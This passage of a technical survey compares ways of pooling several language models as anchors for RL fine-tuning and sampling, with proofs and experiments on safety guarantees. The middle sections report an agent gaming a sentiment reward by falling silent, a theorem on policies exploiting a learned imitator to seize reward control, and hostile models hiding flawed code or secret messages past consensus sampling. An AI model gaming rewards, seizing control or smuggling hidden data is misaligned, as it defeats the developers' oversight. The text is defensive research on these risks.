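A hard veto requires a probability of exactly zero. A developer can create a zero by blocking certain tokens, or by using a sampler that discards all but the most likely tokens and treating what remains as the reference distribution. The difference between a tiny probability and zero matters most at low weights. If reference 2 has a weight of one in a thousand, giving B a probability of 10^-6 raises the penalty on B only from 0.41β to 0.42β, while giving it exactly zero makes the penalty infinite.

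*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that when the reference gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under a reverse penalty. The paper infers that the model cannot collapse onto a small set of actions, which is true only in the sense that no action's probability reaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the better one becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other, so in practice the model will never give the worse one.

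A soft veto can be weak when the reward favours a behaviour. With the same reward advantage and β, reference 2 would have to give B a probability of about 10^-87 for a policy fine-tuned against the equal logarithmic pool to make A and B equally likely. No ordinary model gives a single token so low a probability, though differences of that size can build up over a long response.

*Open-MOPD* (2026) measured how much three teacher models, specialised in mathematics, code and following instructions, disagreed about each token that a student model wrote during training. On average, the teachers' highest and lowest log-probabilities for a token differed by 0.126 nats, a probability ratio of about 1.13. The average gap stayed below 0.27 nats through 300 training steps. The paper set its threshold for a real conflict at 1 nat, a ratio of about 2.7.

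Most token-level vetoes among these teachers were therefore mild. But the measurement covers only text the student had already generated, and much of that is connecting words and formatting that would be likely under any model. A behaviour that one teacher makes very unlikely may never appear in that text.

### When the second teacher knows nothing

Di and colleagues work out two cases in which the pools behave in opposite ways. In both, an expert teacher has weight 0.9, a second teacher has weight 0.1, and one of ten possible responses is correct. There is no reward, so the student learns the pool.

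In the first case, the second teacher is uninformative and gives each of the ten responses a probability of 0.1. The expert gives the correct response a probability q and spreads the rest evenly over the nine wrong ones. The linear pool gives the correct response a probability of 0.9q + 0.01. In the logarithmic pool, the second teacher multiplies every response's probability by the same number, which rescaling removes. Its only remaining effect is the exponent of 0.9 on the expert's probabilities, which makes them slightly more even.

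Di and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool gives the correct response more probability than the linear pool does when q is above a single threshold, which is about 0.76 here.

| Expert's probability for the correct response | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| 0.76 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| 0.99 | 0.901 | 0.980 |

At q = 0.99, the expert's odds of giving the correct response rather than any particular wrong one are 891 to 1. The exponent in the logarithmic pool reduces these odds to about 452 to 1. The linear pool adds 0.01 to the probability of every response, which makes each wrong one about ten times as likely and reduces the odds to 82 to 1. Above the threshold, the logarithmic pool therefore preserves more of the expert's preference for the correct response than the linear pool does when the other teacher is uninformative.

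The theorem assumes a fixed number of responses, and the example has only ten. A language model chooses among vastly more, and the logarithmic pool's advantage eventually disappears as the number grows if the expert's remaining 1% is spread evenly over all the wrong responses. The exponent of 0.9 raises very small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, so the wrong responses' combined share grows with their number. With a million responses, the logarithmic pool gives the correct one 94%, while the linear pool gives it about 89%. The linear pool gives it the higher probability beyond roughly 700 million responses, which is fewer than the number of two-token sequences from a vocabulary of 30,000. With 10^20 responses, the logarithmic pool gives the correct one only 38%.

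How the expert's errors are distributed therefore matters as much as how often it is right. If the expert gave nonzero probability to only nine wrong responses, the logarithmic pool would stay at 98% however many responses there were. Real experts fall somewhere between these extremes. A real model outside its field is also unlikely to be uniform, since it will still give grammatical text a higher probability than noise.

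### When the second teacher is misleading

In the other case, the second teacher gives the correct response a very low probability, ε, and spreads the rest over the wrong responses. The expert still gives the correct response a probability of 0.99, and the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1.

| Second teacher's probability for the correct response | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.891 | 0.969 |
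| 10^-6 | 0.891 | 0.940 |
| 10^-9 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 10^-20 | 0.891 | 0.385 |

With the linear pool, the probability of a correct response is at least 0.9 × 0.99, the product of the expert's weight and the probability the expert gives to correct responses. Di and colleagues prove this bound for any set of correct responses and any second teacher. They also prove that, with the logarithmic pool, a second teacher can push the probability of a correct response arbitrarily close to zero, even if that teacher gives every response a positive probability. This holds whenever the expert's weight and probability are both below one.

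The table shows that the second teacher must be very extreme, a requirement the theorem doesn't quantify. At a weight of 0.1, a thousandfold fall in ε only halves the odds of the correct response. The logarithmic pool gives the correct response a higher probability than the linear pool does until ε falls to about 1.5 × 10^-9, and the correct response remains more likely than not until about 10^-18. A low weight protects well when the choice is between a few short answers, but it is much less reliable for long texts.

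Heskes regards the zero veto as a drawback only if the individual distributions "are not carefully estimated". The probabilities of rare responses are hard to estimate carefully, because a training set contains few or no examples from which a model could learn whether the right value is 10^-6 or 10^-20. The choice between these values makes practically no difference to the linear pool, but in the logarithmic pool it changes the probability of the correct response from 94% to 38%.

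A reward that favours the correct response over the wrong ones can undo much of the damage. With the logarithmic pool at ε = 10^-20, the correct response needs a reward advantage of about 5.1β to return to 99% probability, compared with 2.5β for the linear pool. At β = 0.1, these advantages differ by 0.26. A misleading teacher with a small weight is therefore most dangerous when the reward doesn't distinguish right from wrong, as in distillation without a reward, or when training never produces the correct response and so never scores it.

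### A harmful habit and a missing skill

Suppose reference 1 is a strong coding model and reference 2 is a weaker model with a long record of safe behaviour. On one prompt, B is code with a hidden security flaw, which reference 1 often writes and reference 2 almost never does. On another prompt, B is an efficient algorithm that reference 1 has learned and reference 2 has not. In both cases, reference 1 gives B a probability of 0.4 and reference 2 gives it one in a million.

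The pooled probabilities are then the same too, because none of the pools depends on why reference 2's probability is low. The table shows how often the best policy gives B under a reverse penalty to each pool when the other responses get zero reward.

| r/β for B | Linear | Logarithmic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 97% | 14% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 96% | 7% |
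| 15 | almost 100% | 99.97% | 92% |

At r/β = 5, the logarithmic pool lets the policy use the algorithm on only 14% of attempts, although the reward favours it. The linear pool lets the policy write the flawed code 97% of the time if the reward model doesn't detect the flaw. By r/β = 15, none of the pools prevents the policy from using the algorithm or writing the flawed code. A veto protects against reward errors up to a certain size, but a real skill needs that much extra reward to overcome the veto.

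The reward is the only term that could distinguish a harmful habit from a valuable skill. If it reliably scored flawed code below safe code, the developer would have little need for the veto on that prompt. The veto is most useful where the reward model is wrong, and there the reward doesn't help make this distinction.

The penalties also assume that the policy produces B during training. If a policy starts equal to the pool and writes sixteen responses to the prompt, the chance that B appears at least once is 97% under the linear pool, 1.7% under the logarithmic pool and 0.005% under the harmonic pool. A developer can improve the odds by starting from reference 1, which produces B 40% of the time.

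*SAGE* (2026) describes the missing-skill problem for a single reference and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. It argues that reverse KL training concentrates on lines of reasoning that the reference already favours and neglects correct ones that the reference rarely gives, which keeps training stable but limits exploration. A logarithmic pool extends the problem to several references, since a line of reasoning has to be fairly common under every reference with substantial weight.

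*DemoPSD* (2026) trains a student on a geometric mixture of its own probabilities and those of a teacher with privileged information. The paper chooses this over an arithmetic mixture partly because it suppresses tokens that are likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student. The student gives these tokens low probability because it lacks the teacher's information, not because they are dangerous. A developer merging specialist models would consider the same suppression a drawback.

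The second reason *DemoPSD* gives is that averaging two distributions with different peaks produces a diffuse target with inflated entropy. In the A/B/C example, the entropy is 0.67 nats for each reference, 0.95 for the linear pool and about 0.02 for the logarithmic pool. So the linear pool is more varied than either reference, but all of its variety comes from responses that one of the references often gives.

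Weights that depend on the prompt can separate the habit from the skill in some cases. A developer could give reference 2 a weight of 0.9 on prompts about security and 0.1 on prompts about algorithms. Under the logarithmic pool, the penalty on B would then be 12.0β on security prompts and 1.7β on algorithm prompts. Under the linear pool, the penalties would be closer together, at 2.7β and 0.5β. Prompt-dependent weights fail when the habit and the skill occur on the same prompt, such as when reference 1's flaws are hidden inside efficient algorithms that reference 2 could not have written.

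### How many kinds of response survive

Aminian and colleagues use the textbook labels when comparing their two designs, calling reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". They write that a policy trained with a reverse penalty may give zero probability to responses the reference can produce, while a forward penalty keeps them all and so promotes diversity. The reverse penalty does permit such zeros, but by their own formula the best policy under it gives some probability to every response that the pool does.

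GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the labels fit cases where a distribution is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible enough distribution can match the target under either direction of the penalty, and it then has as many peaks as the target. They argue that the target's number of peaks depends mainly on reward differences, the reference's probabilities and β, and less on the penalty's direction.

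They tested the argument by training a three-billion-parameter language model to print either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the standard runs, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The result supports their claim that a KL penalty doesn't preserve variety by itself. Under their formula, however, equal rewards leave the ratio between two answers unchanged, so the training process probably contributed to the collapse.

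*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that policies collapse onto a few outcomes because they maximise expected reward, and that weak regularisation and poor exploration do not fully explain the collapse. If so, changing the direction of the penalty would not remove the underlying cause.

The penalty's direction still affects how quickly alternatives disappear. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that under a forward penalty, all strategies other than the best one together keep at most (1 − s)·β/Δ of the probability, where s is the best strategy's share under the reference and Δ is its smallest reward advantage over any other. Under a reverse penalty, the limit is ((1 − s)/s)·exp(−Δ/β). With s = 0.2 and Δ = 10β, the limits are 8% and 0.02%. At Δ = 100β, they are 0.8% and about 10^-43. A user who asks repeatedly can still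 get a response that appears about once in a hundred attempts, but has practically no chance of getting one with probability 10^-43.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters more when the model cannot represent its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies that choose each symbol based only on the previous one, starting from eight random base models. At β = 0.02, reverse KL training produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but with very little variety, and its forward KL divergence from the target distribution was 5.86. The policy of the same kind that minimises forward KL reached 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. These results fit the textbook description of reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, and neither policy is satisfactory. Large language models are far more flexible than these policies, but they still cannot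 represent every target.

People have also drawn wrong conclusions about forgetting from the labels. Di and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than supervised fine-tuning did. Lambert explains that the labels would suggest the opposite, since supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL divergence. One explanation Lambert gives for the finding is that supervised fine-tuning moves probability away from old skills to cover its new target, while reinforcement learning can shift responses the policy already gives and leave the rest alone.

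GX-Chen and colleagues word their main claim more cautiously in the version of the paper presented at a 2026 conference. They write in the abstract that the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the target. This fits the evidence better, and it matters more with several references, because the direction of the summed penalties also determines which pool serves as the anchor. In the A/B/C example, the choice between the two main pools changes whether A or B should be more common only when B's reward advantage is between 1.1β and 6.9β. That range is 0.11 to 0.69 at β = 0.1, but only about 0.001 to 0.007 at β = 0.001, where almost any real difference in reward outweighs the choice of pool.

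GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that works with either direction. They pick one good response that the reference often gives, and raise the reward of every other response above a quality threshold by enough to make it equally likely. For a response y and a chosen response z, the new reward is

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

In the task with two numbers, many runs then gave both answers about equally often. On open-ended questions, a reward model not used in training scored the new policies at 1.45 with a reverse penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.28 for the unmodified standard method, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 with the standard method to 4.1 with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one. The standard errors for these averages were about 0.25, so the evidence for greater variety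 is weaker than the evidence for higher scores.

Applied to a logarithmic pool, the adjustment would add 6.9β to B's reward whenever A and B both pass the threshold, exactly offsetting the veto. This would offset the veto on the efficient algorithm that reference 2 never learned. It would also do so for the code with the hidden flaw if the reward model scored that code above the threshold, however low a probability the safer reference gave it.

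## Safety guarantees proved for cautious and permissive pools

A veto makes a harmful response less likely, but how much less depends on numbers a developer rarely knows, such as the probability the safer reference gives that response. Several researchers have tried to prove a stronger guarantee, that a pool stays safe as long as some of its members are safe. The linear pool does badly in these proofs. Pools that use the lowest member probability, or an average of the lowest few, do better. The strongest guarantees require that the system be allowed to sometimes give no answer.

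### A learned reference as a linear pool

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, consider a developer who wants to anchor a policy to a trusted demonstrator, such as a careful person, but has only a model that learned to imitate that person. The imitator is Bayesian: it starts with a set of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each assigning a probability to every possible next action, and reweights them as it observes the demonstrator's actions. Its predictions are a linear pool of these hypotheses, so the pooled references are all guesses about one person.

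Training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, and the reverse KL penalty keeps KL(policy‖imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(policy‖demonstrator). Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Then KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is only about 0.001. If the policy copies the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖demonstrator) is infinite.

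The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how far a policy can exploit this gap. It assumes that the hypotheses include every computable rule for choosing actions, and that each extra bit in the program for a rule halves its prior weight. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. Take any utility function U over histories of a fixed length, and any target v below the highest expected utility achievable according to the imitator's own predictions. Then some policy has an expected utility above v and a KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining history, of less than

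K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits.

In the third term, ξ is the probability the imitator gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and a few other steps, and doesn't depend on E or on the length of the history.

The proof gives every hypothesis a twin that behaves like the original until E happens and then switches to a policy that scores above v. Writing this switch into the program takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the number of bits in the bound, so the twin's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened before, the twin and the original have made identical predictions, and the data have not changed their relative weights. The twins together therefore hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the pool. In any linear pool, the penalty for copying a member with weight w is at most log(1/w), which here is Δ bits.

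This bound covers the agent's whole remaining life. If the switch takes 100 bits to write, the total is at most 69 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

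The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. No real system can run this imitator. Whether the policy would be harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where the reward is flawed and nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as seizing control of the reward.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by fine-tuning an agent to write the teacher's lines in a conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines, and a classifier rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in each student reply. Mixtral was also the reference model. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation instead of a KL penalty.

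With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral tended to continue the silence once it was established. With 10 nats, the agent achieved silence only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent.

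If a policy always shows some behaviour and its KL divergence from its reference is at most 10 nats, the reference must show that behaviour in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the policy diverges more from the people who wrote the training text than from the model trained on it.

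That step rests on a guess about the training data. The experiment used one model and one reward, and Mixtral isn't explicitly a mixture of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show that a policy can incur a one-time KL penalty to enter an unusual pattern and then stay in it with little further penalty, as the theorem predicts.

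### Taking the lowest probability and asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' alternative comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The paper's *pessimistic* imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. The developer sets α to a small number. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. If those hypotheses disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

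Suppose the leading set contains only the two references from the A/B/C example. The lowest probabilities are 0.6 for A and one in a million for both B and C, so the imitator chooses A 60% of the time and asks for help about 40% of the time. The minimum pool at the end of the generalised-mean family rescales the same three numbers to sum to 1, so the 40% goes almost entirely to A, raising its probability to nearly 1.

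Two results make this imitator a safe anchor. First, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the correct hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ that hypothesis never leaves the leading set. Second, as long as it stays there, every policy within a KL divergence b of the pessimistic imitator is also within b of the demonstrator (Theorem 4 in the paper by Cohen and colleagues). This is because the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so log(policy/imitator) is never less than log(policy/demonstrator), and the same holds for their averages.

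Unlike a veto in a logarithmic pool, this protection doesn't shrink with the correct hypothesis's weight, provided the hypothesis makes the leading set.

The drawback is that there may be no policy close to such an anchor. In the example, a policy that always acts diverges from the anchor by at least log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, on each decision of this kind, so twenty such decisions would exceed a budget of 10 nats. If the leading hypotheses have no possible action in common, every policy that acts has an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act, ideally handing the decision to a person.

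The imitator asks for help less often over time. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so the number of requests over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). In a simulation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, an imitator with about half a million hypotheses learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left in any of the twenty runs.

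Both guarantees hold only if the correct hypothesis is in the original set, and the developer has to set α without knowing that hypothesis's prior weight. Nobody has yet found a practical way to approximate this imitator with language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to endorse one where failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect any anchor that prevents radically inhuman behaviour to limit how far a policy can surpass people.

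### Consensus sampling

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start with several finished models, some of which may be unsafe, without assuming that anyone knows which. They are most concerned with harms that can't be detected by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image or a carefully disguised flaw in a long program. If one of k models is unsafe, a linear pool with equal weights returns that model's output one time in k.

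Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of models to treat as safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw a response y from the equal linear pool, by picking a model at random and letting it write.
2. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y, divided by the average of all k.

The algorithm abstains if it rejects R responses in a row. The parameter s sets how cautious it is. At s = k, it accepts every response and is equivalent to the linear pool. At s = 1, its answers follow the rescaled minimum distribution.

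Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and the prompt asks for a program. A and B are sound programs, and C has a hidden flaw. Models 1 and 2 almost never write C, while model 3 usually does.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.000001 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average of all three (linear pool) | 0.433 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
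| Chance of acceptance | 69% | 67% | 0.0004% |
| Consensus sampling, when it answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.000002 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.570 | 0.430 | 0.00016 |

The averages of the two lowest probabilities sum to Z = 0.5, the chance that a round produces an answer. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, which is 50% with one round, 3% with five and 0.1% with ten.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe responses, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to define the unsafe set or recognise its members. In a single round, the chance of returning a response y is its probability in the linear pool times its chance of acceptance. This product equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give y. No choice of s models gives y a lower average, so the product is at most the average over the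 s safest models. Summing over the unsafe responses and then over the R rounds gives the bound. With ten rounds, the bound in the example is ten in a million, and the actual risk is about two in a million.

The logarithmic pool also suppresses the flawed program here, though its risk is about 80 times higher. It is far less robust if model 3 is actively hostile. Suppose model 3 gives the good answers, A and B, probabilities of 10^-20 each and writes C the rest of the time. In the logarithmic pool, the geometric means for A and B fall to about 10^-7, while that for C is about 10^-4, so C gets 99.7% of the probability after rescaling. Consensus sampling would still return C only about 2.5 times in every million answers, because its averages for A and B include a probability from a safe model.

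### When consensus sampling abstains

The risk bound holds whether or not the models agree, but the chance of getting an answer depends on their agreement. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of the two probabilities they give. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half the overlap between the safe ones, whatever probabilities the third gives. An overlap of 0.2 therefore limits the chance of abstaining after R rounds to 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds. Lowering this limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which makes the risk bound 44 times the safe models' average risk.

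The guarantee on abstention holds only if a majority of the models are safe. With s = 1, the risk bound still holds, but one hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything the others would generate.

Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may have very little overlap on long responses. The overlap of two models is at most the sum of the geometric means of their probabilities, the same quantity F that measures disagreement in a logarithmic pool. If that sum is 0.95 at every token, then for a 200-token response it is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. With two models and s = 1, the algorithm would need at least 20,000 rounds to answer half the time. Overlap should be much greater for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers with a fixed form.

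A user who resubmits the prompt after every abstention effectively increases R. If they continue until they get an answer, the risk can reach the safe models' average risk divided by Z. That is twice the average risk in the example, but 100,000 times the average risk if Z is 0.00001.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images from Janus-Pro-7B. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. On 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. These rates are close to the 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% that the theory predicts for this design. However, the two safe sources were the same model and overlapped completely, so the experiment doesn't address the main practical difficulty, which is that safe sources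 may overlap too little.

The proof also shows that a hostile model can communicate at most log₂(R + 1) bits through a response, where R is the number of rounds. With four rounds, this is about 2.3 bits. The card number took 67 bits, so no single response could reveal all of it, but the bound doesn't rule out leaking it over 29 responses.

### Replacing abstention with a fallback

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which always answers. It runs the same first R rounds as consensus sampling. If they all fail, it keeps up to s of the rejected responses, choosing those with the highest chances of acceptance. It then scores each one by adding up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models assign to it, and returns the response with the largest total.

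The new risk bound is

R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe response. The paper argues that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is above zero. But Z also has to be large compared with 1/R. If Z is 0.00001 and R is 100, the algorithm reaches the fallback 99.9% of the time, and the bound is then little better than ρ itself.

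The fallback can also favour the wrong response. Suppose model 3 in the example above always writes the flawed program C, and the algorithm has two rounds. Both rounds fail 36% of the time, and in most of those cases at least one of the rejected responses is C. The algorithm then returns the rejected response with the highest probability under any single model, which is C whenever C is among them, because model 3 gives it a probability of one. The algorithm therefore returns C about 29% of the time, roughly as often as the linear pool would, whereas consensus sampling would have abstained. More rounds reduce the problem, but only because they make the fallback less likely and give it more responses to choose from.

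In the paper's simulations, the new algorithm returned a response from a safe model 77% of the time, compared with 13% for consensus sampling, with abstentions counted as failures. Consensus sampling abstained 76% of the time, and about 52% of the answers it gave came from safe models. The measure is based on which model wrote a response, not on whether the response was harmful, so it doesn't test the original guarantee. An unsafe model can write a harmless response, and consensus sampling is most likely to accept one when other models would also have written it.

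The paper also describes a feedback procedure that excludes the model that gave the highest probability to a response later judged unsafe. This requires someone to recognise unsafe responses, a requirement that consensus sampling was designed to avoid.

### Near access-freeness

Kalai and colleagues built on work by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), who wanted a model that could learn from copyrighted works without reproducing them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* compares the model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given copyrighted work. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits.

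A developer splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. Each work is therefore unseen by one of the two models. The developer then combines the models by taking either the minimum or the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. Using the geometric mean gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool.

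Suppose two models each reproduce one memorised work half the time and otherwise draw from a shared distribution, and neither ever reproduces the other's memorised work. The linear pool reproduces each work 25% of the time, while both of the other pools draw only from the shared distribution.

The minimum has the stronger guarantee. For any set of responses, such as everything that closely resembles a certain novel,

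combined probability ≤ safe model's probability / overlap.

If the overlap is one half, copying is at most twice as likely as it would be for a model that has never seen the novel. For the geometric mean, the KL divergence from each model is at most 2·log₂(1/F), where F is again the sum of the geometric means. This bounds an average, so individual responses can far exceed it. In the A/B/C example, the bound for the logarithmic pool is about 1.5 bits, yet the pool makes B about a thousand times, or 10 bits, more likely than reference 2 does. The rescaled minimum makes B only 1.7 times as likely as reference 2 does. To derive a bound on copying from the KL bound, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities is rarely far from its average.

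### How rescaling can undo the protection

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) shows that the minimum of two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, can still reproduce a training work word for word. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas of a book that only one of the models trained on. That model always responds with the book's exact text, while the other gives every text, including the book's, a tiny probability. The minimum is then zero for every text except the book's, so rescaling raises the book's probability to one, however small it was.

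This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues. The overlap on that prompt equals the second model's minute probability for the book, so the bound is one and guarantees nothing. The rescaling causes the failure, as it did when a hostile model took over the logarithmic pool. If the system used the leftover probability to decline to answer, as the pessimistic imitator does, the book would appear only with the probability the second model gives it.

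Cohen's other main result is that protection for a single prompt doesn't extend to a series of prompts. Even if k is small and the same for every prompt, each response can reveal up to k bits, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the whole training set. The models in both proofs are artificial, and Cohen says near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, found a similar weakness in practice. They trained pairs of models until each had memorised its own 3,000 examples, then combined them by taking an equally weighted geometric mean of their probabilities at every token. On Python programs, the worst 5% of outputs still matched a training example for around 280 characters on average, compared with about 1,400 for the original models.

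The remedy keeps the logarithmic form but lets the exponents change at each token. The method chooses them to minimise the larger of the two divergences, counting the text written so far, which gives less influence to whichever model has dominated. If one model starts to dominate because it has memorised a passage, the other gains influence and makes the passage less likely to continue. Matches on the Python programs fell to about 70 characters. On a separate programming test, the combined model solved 47% of problems, compared with 42% and 43% for the original pair. The method still requires the copyrighted material to be split so that no protected work is in both halves of the data.

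That separation is difficult because, as Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), a model trained without one work may have been trained on another that borrows from it. They also argue that such guarantees are too strict, because copyright law allows some uses of protected material. Aloni Cohen agrees that no formula can capture copyright law, but replies that Vyas and colleagues never claimed that one could. He adds that a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement is still useful. Vyas and colleagues had already warned about shared content, and proposed splitting the data into m + 1 parts if a work might appear in up to m training examples, so that at least one model is trained without it.

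### What each proof assumes

| Method | What has to be true | If the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic imitator | A leading hypothesis matches the demonstrator | It asks the demonstrator |
| Consensus sampling | At least s models rarely give unsafe responses | It abstains |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | Most models are safe, and Z is large compared with 1/R | It returns a rejected response |
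| Rescaled minimum | The model that never saw a work rarely produces it | It rescales, and the bound weakens |

Each method depends on some model or hypothesis not sharing the fault. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two or more models have one is about 0.7%. If all three inherit the flaw from a common base model, that chance is 5%, and consensus sampling with s = 2 offers no more protection than a single model. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while the same jailbreak prompt often works on many.

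Training models independently makes them less likely to share a fault, but it also tends to reduce the overlap between their output distributions. If a developer fine-tuned several models from one base, consensus sampling would return answers more often, but the developer would have less reason to trust them.

Most of these guarantees also cover only responses drawn directly from the pool. The exception is the pessimistic imitator, whose theorem covers policies anchored to it. Suppose a policy is anchored to one of the pools from the three-program example and allowed a KL divergence of 1 nat. If the reward pushed it towards the flawed program, it could write that program about 93% of the time with the linear pool, 17% with the logarithmic pool, and 10% with the distribution from consensus sampling. The risk under consensus sampling is initially two in a million, but even this small divergence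 lets the policy multiply it about 50,000 times.

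## Pooling whole responses versus single tokens when sampling

The pools so far have treated each response as a single outcome with a single probability. But a language model writes one token at a time, and most methods for combining models pool the next-token probabilities, pick a token and repeat. This takes little extra computation, because each model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. However, the resulting responses generally don't follow the distribution you get by pooling whole-response probabilities.

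In the A/B/C example, suppose B and C begin with the same word and A begins with another. Both references give A's first word probability 0.6 and the shared word 0.4, so their logarithmic pool does too. After the shared word, reference 1 almost always continues with B and reference 2 with C, so the equally weighted pool splits evenly between them. Token-level logarithmic pooling therefore gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same as linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling of whole responses gives 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001.

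The veto disappears because token-level pooling merges responses that begin the same way before pooling them, and the logarithmic pool lacks the marginalisation property. If the three responses began with different words, the veto would remain. This may partly explain why Abad and colleagues, who took an equal geometric mean of two models at every token, found that the combined model still copied long stretches of Python.

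### The linear pool's changing weights

One can sample from the whole-response linear pool by picking a reference at random and generating the entire response with it. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, show that sampling from the averaged next-token probabilities is equivalent to picking a reference at random for each token. Running one model per token instead of all of them made their sampler 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as ordinary averaging. However, it samples from the token-level average, which is a different distribution from the whole-response linear pool.

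Suppose a prompt asks for an American city. Reference 1 starts with "New" 99.9% of the time and always follows it with "York". Reference 2 usually answers "Boston", but starts with "New" 0.1% of the time and then always writes "Orleans". Averaging whole-response probabilities with equal weights gives "New Orleans" a probability of 0.05%. Averaging token by token gives "New" a probability of 50%, then "Orleans" a probability of 50% after "New", so "New Orleans" appears 25% of the time, although neither reference gives it more than 0.1%.

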